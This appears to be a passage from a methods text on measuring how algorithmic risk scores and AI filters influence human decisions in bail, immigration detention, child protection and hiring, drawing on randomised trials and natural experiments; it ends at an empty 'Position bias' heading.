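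## Field trials that withhold the AI output at random

A field trial measures an AI step's influence in ordinary use, where the cases are real and the software makes its own mistakes at the usual rate. Most field trials randomise only whether the decision-maker sees the output, not its content.

### How the design works

The software processes every case and stores the result, even if nobody will see it. A random rule then determines whether the decision-maker sees the result. They decide as usual, with the rest of the file available, and the researchers compare the decisions made with and without the result.

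Much of the analysis depends on computing the AI output even when the judge won't see it. Researchers can then compare high-scoring cases in which the judge saw the score with high-scoring cases in which the judge didn't. The hidden outputs also make the agreement rate useful, because if judges match visible recommendations more often than hidden ones, the difference is an effect of showing them.

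Researchers usually analyse each case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the decision-maker never looked at the output. This measures the effect of having access to the output. Staff might consult the output mainly in difficult cases, so comparing those cases with all the others would be misleading. Grimon and Mills report that child-protection teams in their Colorado trial consulted the risk score in at least 73% of decisions. If teams read the score in exactly 73% of cases, and an unread score has no effect, a 3-point effect of access would imply an effect of about 4 points (3 ÷ 0.73) in the cases where they read it.

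### The Dane County bail trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. It tested the PSA at first hearings after arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between a *signature bond*, where the arrestee signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, which the arrestee has to deposit to be released.

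A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. This works as well as tossing a coin if nobody can influence the numbers, and only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the arrestee's job, family or record.

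The trial tested the whole printout, so some of its effect could have come from the summary of past convictions rather than the scores.

The random assignment ran for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 12 months of cases and followed each arrestee for a year. For people arrested more than once, they used only the first hearing, which left 1,891 cases.

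| Judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail of up to $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, so the average effect was practically zero. This doesn't show that the judge ignored the printout.

The printout made the judge more likely to require cash bail where the PSA recommended it and less likely elsewhere. The first effect was larger (8.3 percentage points compared with 3.4) but applied to only about 36% of cases. Per 100 cases, the printout therefore added about 3.0 decisions to require cash bail (0.36 × 8.3) and removed about 2.2 (0.64 × 3.4), a net increase of less than one. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 points as a result, with a standard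 error of 2.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Decisions also shifted in opposite directions by sex and age. With the printout, the share of women who received signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Among arrestees aged 46 or over, the share rose from 73% to 81%. Among those aged 29 to 35, the judge set cash bail above $1,000 in 13% of cases, up from 7%. These differences are weaker evidence than the split by recommendation. The trial included only 400 women, and with five age groups, one or two could easily stand out by chance. There was also no obvious reason to expect these differences in advance, whereas anyone would expect recommendations of cash bail and of release to have opposite effects.

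### Which arrestees the printout affected

The number of changed decisions doesn't show whether the changes were good ones. To investigate this, Imai and colleagues used *principal stratification*, which means sorting cases by how something would turn out under each of two or more conditions. The earlier child-protection example sorted families in this way by their potential decisions. Imai and colleagues instead sort arrestees by their potential behaviour:

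| Type of arrestee | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

They assume that detaining someone never causes that person to commit a crime. They acknowledge that this could fail for bail decisions, since the financial strain of paying bail might lead someone to crime.

D(1) and D(0) are the judge's potential decisions with and without the printout, coded 1 for detention and 0 for release. The printout's effect on each type of arrestee is the average of D(1) − D(0) within that type. A helpful tool would make this average positive for preventable cases and negative for safe ones. For risky cases, the right direction depends on how much weight a court gives to the downsides of detention.

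A trial can reveal the direction of the score's effect on one type of arrestee, even though nobody can tell which type a particular arrestee belongs to. Suppose that showing judges a score reduces new crimes from 28 to 26 per 100 arrestees. Arrestees don't know whether the judge saw the score, so it can affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. Judges who saw the score must therefore have detained two more preventable arrestees per 100, on balance. If 20 of the 100 were preventable, the score raised the detention rate for that type by 10 percentage points. The trial doesn't show how many were preventable, so it can't determine the size of the effect.

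To estimate the size, Imai and colleagues assume that their data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour. This assumption is strong because the judge sometimes heard about the arrestee's job or family, which the data leave out. They repeated the analysis assuming different amounts of hidden influence and got broadly similar results, although the estimates for women became much less certain.

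Because cash bail could be small or large, the actual analysis splits preventable cases by how much bail would be enough, which gives four types. For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67% of arrestees were safe, the two preventable types made up 13%, and 20% were risky. The printout had little overall effect on decisions about any type. There were tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women of every type, which suggests that it did not help the judge tell the types apart. For men, there were tentative signs of harsher decisions towards those who would commit a violent crime if released and little change for safe arrestees, which is closer to what a useful tool would do. The printout seemed to widen the existing gap in how the judge treated men and women, but it had no clear effect on racial differences among men.

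These effects are still averages, so opposite changes within one type of arrestee can cancel out.

### Measuring a change in errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed a slightly updated version of the same data with fewer assumptions. They judged each decision only by what the arrestee would do on a signature bond. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the arrestee then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the arrestee would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can identify the first kind of mistake from court records but not the second, because they can't observe how arrestees given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

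Random assignment avoids this problem because about the same share of arrestees in each group should be people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 72 of every 100. If the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those 72 without the PSA and 53 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 20 cases to 19. If the share were 80, unnecessary cash bail would fall from 28 cases to 27. The drop is one case either way, so researchers can measure the change in the error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

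The real figures are close to these. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, arrestees who received a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Both changes could easily be due to chance, as could the changes Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated for missed court dates and violent crimes.

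The method also bounds how well the PSA would have done if it had set bail alone, although the trial had no group in which it did. For violent crime, the PSA would have made clearly more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. This may be why moving the judge's decisions towards the PSA did not make them more accurate.

Both analyses use interim data from a single court. They also leave out other conditions of release, such as monitoring and drug testing, so the printout could have influenced those without affecting these results.

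### Three child-protection trials

Grimon and Mills randomised families, because a single decision about an investigation covers every child in the home. The 4,681 children in their trial came from 2,832 referrals, so the trial contained fewer separate decisions than children. If someone reported a family again during the 17-month trial, the family stayed in the same group. Teams used the same software screen for every family, but it showed no scores for families in the control group.

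The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects a child's predicted chance of entering foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the household's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind it, and their training discouraged them from deciding by the score alone.

An earlier version of the study reported that workers who could see the scores investigated fewer high-scoring families and more low-scoring ones than the control group did, while the overall rate of investigations held steady. The 2025 version reports only that investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. If the earlier finding is right, the software moved decisions away from its own ranking, and an auditor who compared agreement rates would have seen agreement fall.

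Notes from the team meetings suggest that workers with scores spent more of their time on the new allegation because the score already summarized the family's history. A family with a long record may get a high score even when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. A team that concentrates on the report might close that case, while a team working through years of old records might be more inclined to investigate. Children in the group with scores had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, so the scores' influence appears to have been substantial and beneficial.

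*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

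Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills say they randomised differently in their own trial so that they could study effects over a longer period.

### Why effects vary by score and by agency

A score can change a decision only when the decision-maker might reasonably go either way. In the Colorado county, state law requires workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the family's history, so a low score should make no difference. The Dane County results fit this idea. Without the printout, the judge required cash bail in 43% of the cases where the PSA recommended it and in 15% of the others. The printout had a larger effect in the first group, which probably contained more close calls.

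Scores at the top of the scale may also be more informative. The Colorado software showed a predicted chance of foster care of less than 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The last five steps raise the predicted risk by 34 percentage points, more than twice as much as the 14 steps before them. If the Northampton scale is similar, that would help explain why the effects there were concentrated among the highest scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Colorado teams also used an uneven scale of this kind and did not investigate more high-scoring children.

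The two agencies were also making different decisions. The Colorado teams chose whether to send an investigator, and the investigators did not have access to the score. Baron and colleagues report effects on foster care and services, which usually come later. Office rules could also matter. The Colorado agency left workers free to disregard the score, while Allegheny County's approval rule makes its highest-risk label harder to disregard. There are too few trials, with too many differences between them, to tell which explanation matters most. A county considering a similar tool can't safely assume that either result will apply to it.

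Randomising across all scores at least lets researchers see these patterns. Non-randomised studies that compare cases just above and below a cut-off measure the effect only near it.

### When one case affects another

These comparisons assume that showing the output on one case does not affect decisions on other cases. This assumption can fail when staff are limited. Suppose an agency receives 100 referrals and can investigate 30, and without scores it would investigate 15 in each half. It then shows scores on one half, and supervisors investigate 18 referrals there and only 12 in the other half. The estimated effect would be a 12-point increase in the investigation rate, from 24% to 36%. But if the agency showed scores on every referral, it would still investigate 30, so the average effect on the investigation rate would be zero.

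A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may also start to apply the same factors to cases without one. That would make the two groups of cases more alike, so the trial would underestimate the printout's influence.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how the recommendations a judge sees might change the judge's responsiveness. It defines responsiveness as the probability of following a recommendation that differs from the judge's own choice. Responsiveness might rise as the judge sees recommendations more often and gets used to relying on them. It might fall if the judge sees more high-risk warnings than they can act on, or sees many recommendations turn out to be wrong.

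In the simplest version of the model, responsiveness depends only on how often the judge has seen the tool:

responsiveness = b + a × (share of past cases with a recommendation)

Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and in 20 of every 100 cases the tool recommends detaining someone the judge would otherwise release. In the rest, its recommendation matches the judge's own decision. A judge who sees the recommendation in half of all cases has a responsiveness of 0.4, so the tool adds 8 detentions per 100 cases in which it is shown. A judge who always sees it has a responsiveness of 0.6, so it adds 12. A trial that showed the tool in a random half of cases would measure an effect of 8 points, but the court would get 12 by using the tool in every case. If too many warnings made the judge less responsive, the trial would instead overestimate the effect.

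Raji and Liu also ran simulations based on the Dane County data, with invented judges who responded to the PSA only if they saw it often enough. Changing how cases were divided among these judges changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but very little for white men. The simulations show how large the problem could be, but they aren't evidence about how real judges behave.

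Imai and colleagues tested for spillover in the real trial by checking whether the judge's decisions on one hearing date depended on how many cases had a printout on the previous date. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71), but by their own calculation, the test had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, one that nearly tripled the odds of a harsher decision. Raji and Liu argue that such a test would also miss a gradual change in the judge's habits. The judge saw the printout in about half of all cases throughout the trial, so a habit formed this way would soon affect all hearing dates equally. Their objection seems right. The test is some evidence against an effect from one hearing date to the next, but it can't show what would happen if the judge saw the printout in every case.

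### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi separate the influence of a tool on the present decision from the influence of having used it before. In a simplified version of their notation, Y(past, now) is the outcome of a decision, where 1 means the decision-maker has the tool and 0 means they don't. For example, Y(0, 1) is the outcome when someone uses the tool for the first time. They define the effects using outcomes for patients or defendants, but the same definitions work for the decisions themselves.

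Suppose some radiologists have been reading scans for a year. They would read 70 of every 100 correctly today if they had never had an AI tool, and 80 if they got it for the first time today. If they had used the tool all year, they would read 76 correctly with it today and 66 without it.

| Effect | What it compares | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Always having the tool with never having it | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
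| Immediate | Getting the tool for the first time now with never having it | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Always having the tool with getting it for the first time now | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling | Losing the tool now after always having it with never having it | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 10 − 4 = 6. The tool still helps, but less than it did at first, and the radiologists have lost some of their own skill. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see a six-point benefit and have no reason to suspect that better training might recover the four points lost to habituation.

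A trial that shows the tool's output for a random half of scans may not measure any of these four effects. If halving use also halves habituation and loss of skill, the radiologists will read 78 of every 100 scans correctly with the tool and 68 without it. The trial will show a gain of 10 points, partly because the radiologists have become worse at reading scans alone, but a hospital that introduces the tool for every scan will gain only 6 points.

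Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which at least some participants used the tool repeatedly. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the tool's effect changed with use or persisted after it was taken away.

The proposed *stepped double wedge* design randomises people instead of cases to estimate all four effects. One group always has the tool, one never has it, one gains it at staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can estimate the immediate effect by comparing people who have just received the tool with those who have never had it. They can estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the tool with that same group.

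The staggered design needs many more decision-makers than case-by-case randomisation, because people differ in how well they decide and only some of them contribute to each comparison. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a setting in which people came to rely on the tool more as they used it. The staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The median trial in their review had 89. For a trial of that size, case-by-case randomisation may well give the better estimate of the global effect, despite its bias, but it offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

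The design also requires that participants don't influence one another. In the Colorado trial, about 170 workers made decisions in teams of around six whose members changed daily. Giving the score to only some workers would have been pointless, since they would have discussed it with the others in the same meeting. A staggered trial would have had to start and stop the tool for whole offices at a time, which would have required many counties to take part.

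## Natural experiments with outages, cut-offs and software changes

Most organisations introduce an AI tool without running a trial. To measure its influence afterwards, researchers need similar cases where the tool's output differed for some other reason, such as a new law that changed its recommendations or a computer fault that corrupted its scores. The comparison is a *natural experiment* if that reason has nothing to do with the cases themselves. Each of the four common designs relies on an assumption that a well-run trial would not need.

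| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Cases just below and just above a score threshold | Nothing else relevant changes at the threshold |
| Before and after | Decisions shortly before and after a software change | Nothing else relevant changed at the same time |
| Availability | Periods when staff could and could not see the output | Any other difference between the periods stayed the same |
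| Faulty output | Cases with correct and incorrect outputs | The fault was unrelated to the features of the case |

### A bail cut-off in Kentucky

Many tools turn a detailed score into a few categories, so people with almost the same score can get different labels or recommendations. If the people just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise alike, a difference in how often the two groups get a certain decision is an effect of the label or recommendation. The estimate applies only to cases near the cut-off.

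Kentucky judges set bail during a short phone call with a court officer, who could tell them whether a points checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and high risk began at 14. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The checklist and risk levels stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could use the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

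A prediction estimates what a defendant will do, while a recommendation also reflects a choice about how much risk to accept. The law recommended release without money bail in about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. Albright calculates that the law would have matched the judges' existing leniency if it had recommended such release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

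After the law, defendants just below the high-risk threshold were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole difference, because the risk label and the mix of defendants also changed at the threshold. About 40% of those just below it had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 60% of those just above. Checklists scored in whole points are prone to such jumps. In the scoring table that McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, a pending case added seven points and a felony conviction added one, so people with neighbouring totals could have quite different records. De-Arteaga and colleagues rejected a cut-off design for Allegheny County's child-protection tool for a similar reason.

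Albright dealt with this by measuring the same jump before the law, when the labels and felony records already differed but the recommendation didn't yet exist. The low–moderate threshold served as a check, because the recommendation under the law was the same on both sides of it.

| Extra chance of avoiding money bail just below the threshold | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
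| Moderate–high threshold | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low–moderate threshold | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 points would be the effect of the recommendation if judges had always heard the risk level, but discussing it was optional before the law and compulsory afterwards. Albright used the low–moderate threshold to estimate how often judges had heard the risk level before the law. If the label's full effect at that threshold was 9.9 points and its effect before the law was 7.9, judges had heard it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

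Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from the 20% of cases in which judges newly heard the label. At the moderate–high threshold, the label's full effect could be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), even if felony records had no effect. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, and subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%.

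This range is less certain than it looks because the data cover less than three months before the law, and the 2-point change behind the 80% figure is not statistically significant. If judges had heard the label in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero.

A broader comparison, using all of the roughly 131,000 cases, found that leniency towards low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This estimate covers many more people than the cut-off estimate, but it also includes any effect of making judges hear the risk level. The influence was large even though the agreement rate was low, since judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

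### A software change in immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

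*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5% of decisions, so the change must have affected at least half of the people officers would otherwise have released. Officers overrode the detention recommendation only slightly more often than before, and when they ordered release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

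The design works only if nothing else affected releases at the same time. The software change was part of a wider policy. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes an official explanation that ICE removed the recommendation to align its processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. If managers also told officers that week to release fewer people, the estimate would include the effect of that instruction.

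*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found that officers in ICE's New York office had already started departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software update. Suppose releases fell from 14% to 10% between February and June because of the new policy, then to 5% on the day of the update. A comparison of 2016 with 2018 would attribute all nine points to the software, when it caused only five. Hausman avoids most of this problem by looking for a sudden break at the date of the update.

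Koulish and Evans also report that ICE had revised an earlier version of the tool to accommodate supervisors' disagreements with it. Such a revision raises the agreement rate even if the software influences no one, because it brings the software's recommendations closer to the supervisors' own decisions.

Hausman's estimate applies to ICE decisions around June 2017. It measures the effect of the whole update, which changed the tool's flight-risk scores as well as its recommendations, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. Applying the result to judges would also be risky, because they don't answer to a supervisor in the way ICE officers do.

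Researchers can check a before-and-after comparison by repeating it around a date when nothing changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for Allegheny County, where investigations had shifted towards higher-scoring families after the tool arrived in August 2016. They compared 2015 with the first part of 2016, both before the tool, and found similar investigation rates at each score. An existing trend is therefore an unlikely explanation for the later shift.

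Even so, researchers have reached different conclusions about the same tool. In their longer analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigation rates for referrals with and without Black children differed by nine points both before and after the tool was introduced. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home. The studies compare slightly different groups, which may explain some of the disagreement.

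### Mornings with a score and afternoons without one

Because of a technical limit, child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to study the scoring tool, which the county introduced in December 2021. The data contain 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one referral.

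Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and were more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. They did not investigate more high-risk referrals. The effects appeared mainly in the first few months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time.

The design assumes that any other difference between morning and afternoon decisions would have stayed the same. After the tool arrived, morning teams sent 48% of referrals for investigation or assessment and afternoon teams sent 37%, although the average risk score was about the same. This gap alone doesn't show that the score increased investigations, because morning teams may have investigated more families all along, and the two sessions also handled somewhat different referrals.

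The obvious solution is to subtract the morning–afternoon gap that existed before the tool, which is called a *difference-in-differences* design. The researchers say in the paper's abstract that they used this design, but in the limitations section they say they could not, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart in the earlier period. They instead adjusted for supervisors, dates and features of the referrals, which is a much weaker safeguard.

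The main regressions also use far fewer records than the headline number. One set uses 6,845 records to compare referrals by whether the team used the score, and another uses about 22,800 to compare them by whether the score was available. Availability is the better comparison, as it would be in a randomised trial, because teams chose when to look at the score.

With the fullest adjustments, using the score was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk referrals. Having the score available was associated with a rate about 4 points lower for low-risk referrals and about 5 points higher for high-risk ones. A smaller difference is expected for availability because not every team with access looked at the score, but this can't explain the higher rate among high-risk referrals. The study is reasonable evidence that the score did not transform decisions,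 but weak evidence about which decisions it changed.

The fading is also hard to interpret. Staff may have stopped paying attention to the score, or, because the same person could work in both sessions, they may have applied lessons from the scores in the afternoon. That carry-over would hide the tool's influence, as it can in a randomised trial. Haim and Vaithianathan think it is unlikely because each worker saw the scores only occasionally.

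The findings apply to referrals that reached an ordinary team meeting. Hotline supervisors handled emergencies and the clearest dismissals without one.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some families' scores from incomplete histories. The earlier comparison of these cases covered families who should have received the "mandatory screen-in" label. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared families whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores differed.

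Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, these rates would have been about equal. Their extra suspicion seems justified, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Many of the staff had learned to make these decisions from the county's records before the tool existed, so newer workers might have relied more on the displayed score.

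This doesn't show that the wrong scores had no influence. In their longer analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the errors from features of the case, which confirms that the fault was not random. Suppose that, with correct scores, staff would investigate 70% of ordinary high-risk families but 80% of those affected by the fault, because their situations are worse. If the wrongly low scores then stop ten investigations per hundred affected families, staff will investigate 70% of both groups. The scores would appear to have no effect, even though they changed at least one in ten decisions about the affected families.

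De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that their method can rule out staff following the score indiscriminately, but can't by itself prove automation bias. That seems right, though staff who don't follow the score blindly may still be influenced by it. Most errors were fairly small, and many families who wrongly lost the mandatory label still had a high displayed score, so staff had some warning.

The opposite error, a mandatory label on a family that shouldn't have had one, occurred in only 41 referrals. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar ones without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at errors of commission, but the cases are too few to be confident, and any effect could also come from the label's approval rule.

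### Cover from blame

Albright argues that recommendations can change decisions by changing who takes the blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release shifts part of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the legislature that made the recommendation.

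In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of detention × cost of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

Suppose money bail would lead to detention half the time, and the judge rates the harm of detaining someone at 2. The expected harm of money bail is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. The judge predicts a 20% chance of misconduct and rates the harm to themselves from a visible mistake at 10, so the expected harm of release is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces the harm of a mistake to 4, the expected harm of release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the defendant while still predicting a 20% chance of misconduct.

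The results fit much better with the idea that the recommendation gave judges cover from blame than with the main alternative, that judges learned something about the defendant from it. The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, which most judges already heard, so learning should have changed few decisions. Cover from blame should have made judges more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants only.

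They don't entirely rule out learning. Judges knew that "moderate" meant less risk than "high", but not what probability it stood for. A recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants could have persuaded them that these people were safer than they had thought.

Albright's most convincing test avoids this problem by looking at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, but leniency towards them rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

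This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but it doesn't show that blame was the reason. The same pattern would appear if judges felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or if they wanted to avoid giving the reason required for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. A more direct test might compare judges about to face an election, who would have more to lose from a visible mistake, with judges who were not.

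The ICE results also count against learning as the main explanation. When a tool recommends detention for over nine in ten people, the recommendation gives little information about any one of them, so officers who used it to judge risk should have started to discount it, but they barely did. Before the update, they overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention ones. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could obedience to managers who wanted more detention, especially since supervisors overruled more of the officers' releases after the update.

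De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges became more lenient when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence for a violent offence as too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The idea that recommendations protect judges from blame explains the leniency well, but it explains the discounting less well, because a judge who goes below a harsh recommendation should be especially exposed to criticism.

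Judges and child-protection staff can also respond to a label when it doesn't change the recommended action. In Kentucky, being rated low instead of moderate risk raised the likelihood of leniency by 9.9 percentage points after the law, although the recommendation was the same for both ratings. Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a similar effect at the four thresholds where their tool's display changed colour, none of which had an official action attached. Most of the colour changes made no clear difference, but investigations rose where the display turned from orange to red.

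## Triage and ranking, which decide what cases a person sees

In the studies so far, the case usually reached a person with or without the software's output. Triage and ranking software can influence decisions earlier, by determining which cases a person opens. Such software is now common in hiring. Smith (2026), writing for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen job applicants.

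### Why override records miss this influence

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. An AI filter passes 100 of them to a recruiter, who interviews 10. The recruiter never saw the other 900 applications, so had no opportunity to disagree with the software about them. An auditor who looked only at the recruiter's recorded decisions might conclude that the software has little influence, because the recruiter turned down 90 of the 100 people it had passed.

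The agreement rate also doesn't show whom the recruiter would have interviewed without the filter. It is 10% if the auditor counts only the applications the recruiter saw, and 91% if the auditor also counts the filter's 900 rejections as agreement, because the recruiter did not interview those people.

### Letting rejected applicants through at random

A company can find out more with a *random bypass*, which sends the person a random sample of the rejected cases as if the filter had passed them. The sample has to be random because hand-picked rejects would probably be stronger than the rest. It also has to be unmarked, because knowing that the software had rejected someone might influence a recruiter.

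Suppose the company lets 45 of the 900 rejected applicants through. The recruiter now has 145 applications but still only 10 interviews, and chooses 3 of the 45 and 7 of the other 100. The obvious calculation is:

3 ÷ 45 × 900 = 60

The recruiter interviews only 10 people, so this result can't mean that the filter caused the recruiter to miss 60 people they would have interviewed. The calculation ignores the three people who lost their interviews to the three extra applicants.

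The 60 is about how many rejected applicants the recruiter would choose in total if the company divided the 900 into 20 batches of 45 and repeated the test with each batch. The recruiter would have 10 new interviews to give in each test, or 200 in all. A rejected applicant would therefore have had about a 1 in 15 chance of an interview if they had got past the filter while most of the others stayed out.

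To estimate what would happen without the filter, we also have to assume that the recruiter's choices in the test, 6.7% of the rejected applicants and 7% of the passed ones, reflect the relative rates for the whole pool. Interviews would then be split 60 to 7 between the 900 rejected applicants and the 100 passed ones, so the rejected applicants would get about nine of the ten. On this estimate, the filter changed the outcome for at least 18 people, nine who lost an interview and nine who gained one. They make up only 1.8% of applicants, but the filter changed who got nine of the ten interviews.

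The ratio might not hold. Choosing 10 people from 1,000 requires a stricter standard than choosing 10 from 145, and the filter may be better at identifying outstanding applicants than adequate ones. The sample is also small, with 3 choices out of 45, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.4% to 18%. But even at 1.4%, rejected applicants would get about six of the ten interviews because there are so many of them.

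Spreading the test over many vacancies, with a few extra applicants in each, would disturb the recruiter's choices less. Another solution is to show each recruiter applicants from only one experimental group. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes an experiment with this design, which tested whether reports from AI-run interviews help recruiters. Applicants with a report did not compete with applicants without one for a place on the same recruiter's shortlist. A company could test a filter in the same way by giving some recruiters the filtered list and others a random list of the same length.

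### A bypass without a fixed quota

Adding up missed choices does make sense when an employer will take anyone good enough. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied a company that wanted as many qualified software engineers as it could find. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and picked out roughly 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of a job offer. A random half of these skipped human screening and got an interview automatically, while the other half were screened as usual.

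The company hid the experiment from recruiters and interviewers. Applicants who got an automatic interview appeared in the database as if a human screener had selected them. Otherwise, a recruiter might have noticed that someone they would have rejected was getting an interview, and judged later applicants differently.

Many of the 800 would have got an interview anyway, so Cowgill needed to separate out those whom only the algorithm would have chosen:

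success rate of the extra interviews = (extra job offers) ÷ (extra interviews)

Suppose there are 400 people in each half. In the automatic group, all 400 get interviews and 120 get offers. Recruiters interview 240 of the other 400, and 60 of those get offers. The bypass therefore added 160 interviews and 60 offers, or 37.5 offers per 100 added interviews. Because there is no quota, we can reasonably say that the recruiters' screening led to about 60 fewer offers in the half they screened.

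In the real experiment, applicants whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both would have chosen. Cowgill acknowledges that the method would fail if the employer had a fixed number of jobs. The company had to interview more applicants to run the experiment, and it set the 10% threshold partly to keep the extra work manageable.

A test at one company can still understate a filter's effect on an applicant, because getting past the filter once would not show the effect of being excluded by many employers. Smith reports on research by Bommasani and colleagues which found that employers often buy from the same few vendors, so the same person can be rejected repeatedly.

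### Position bias

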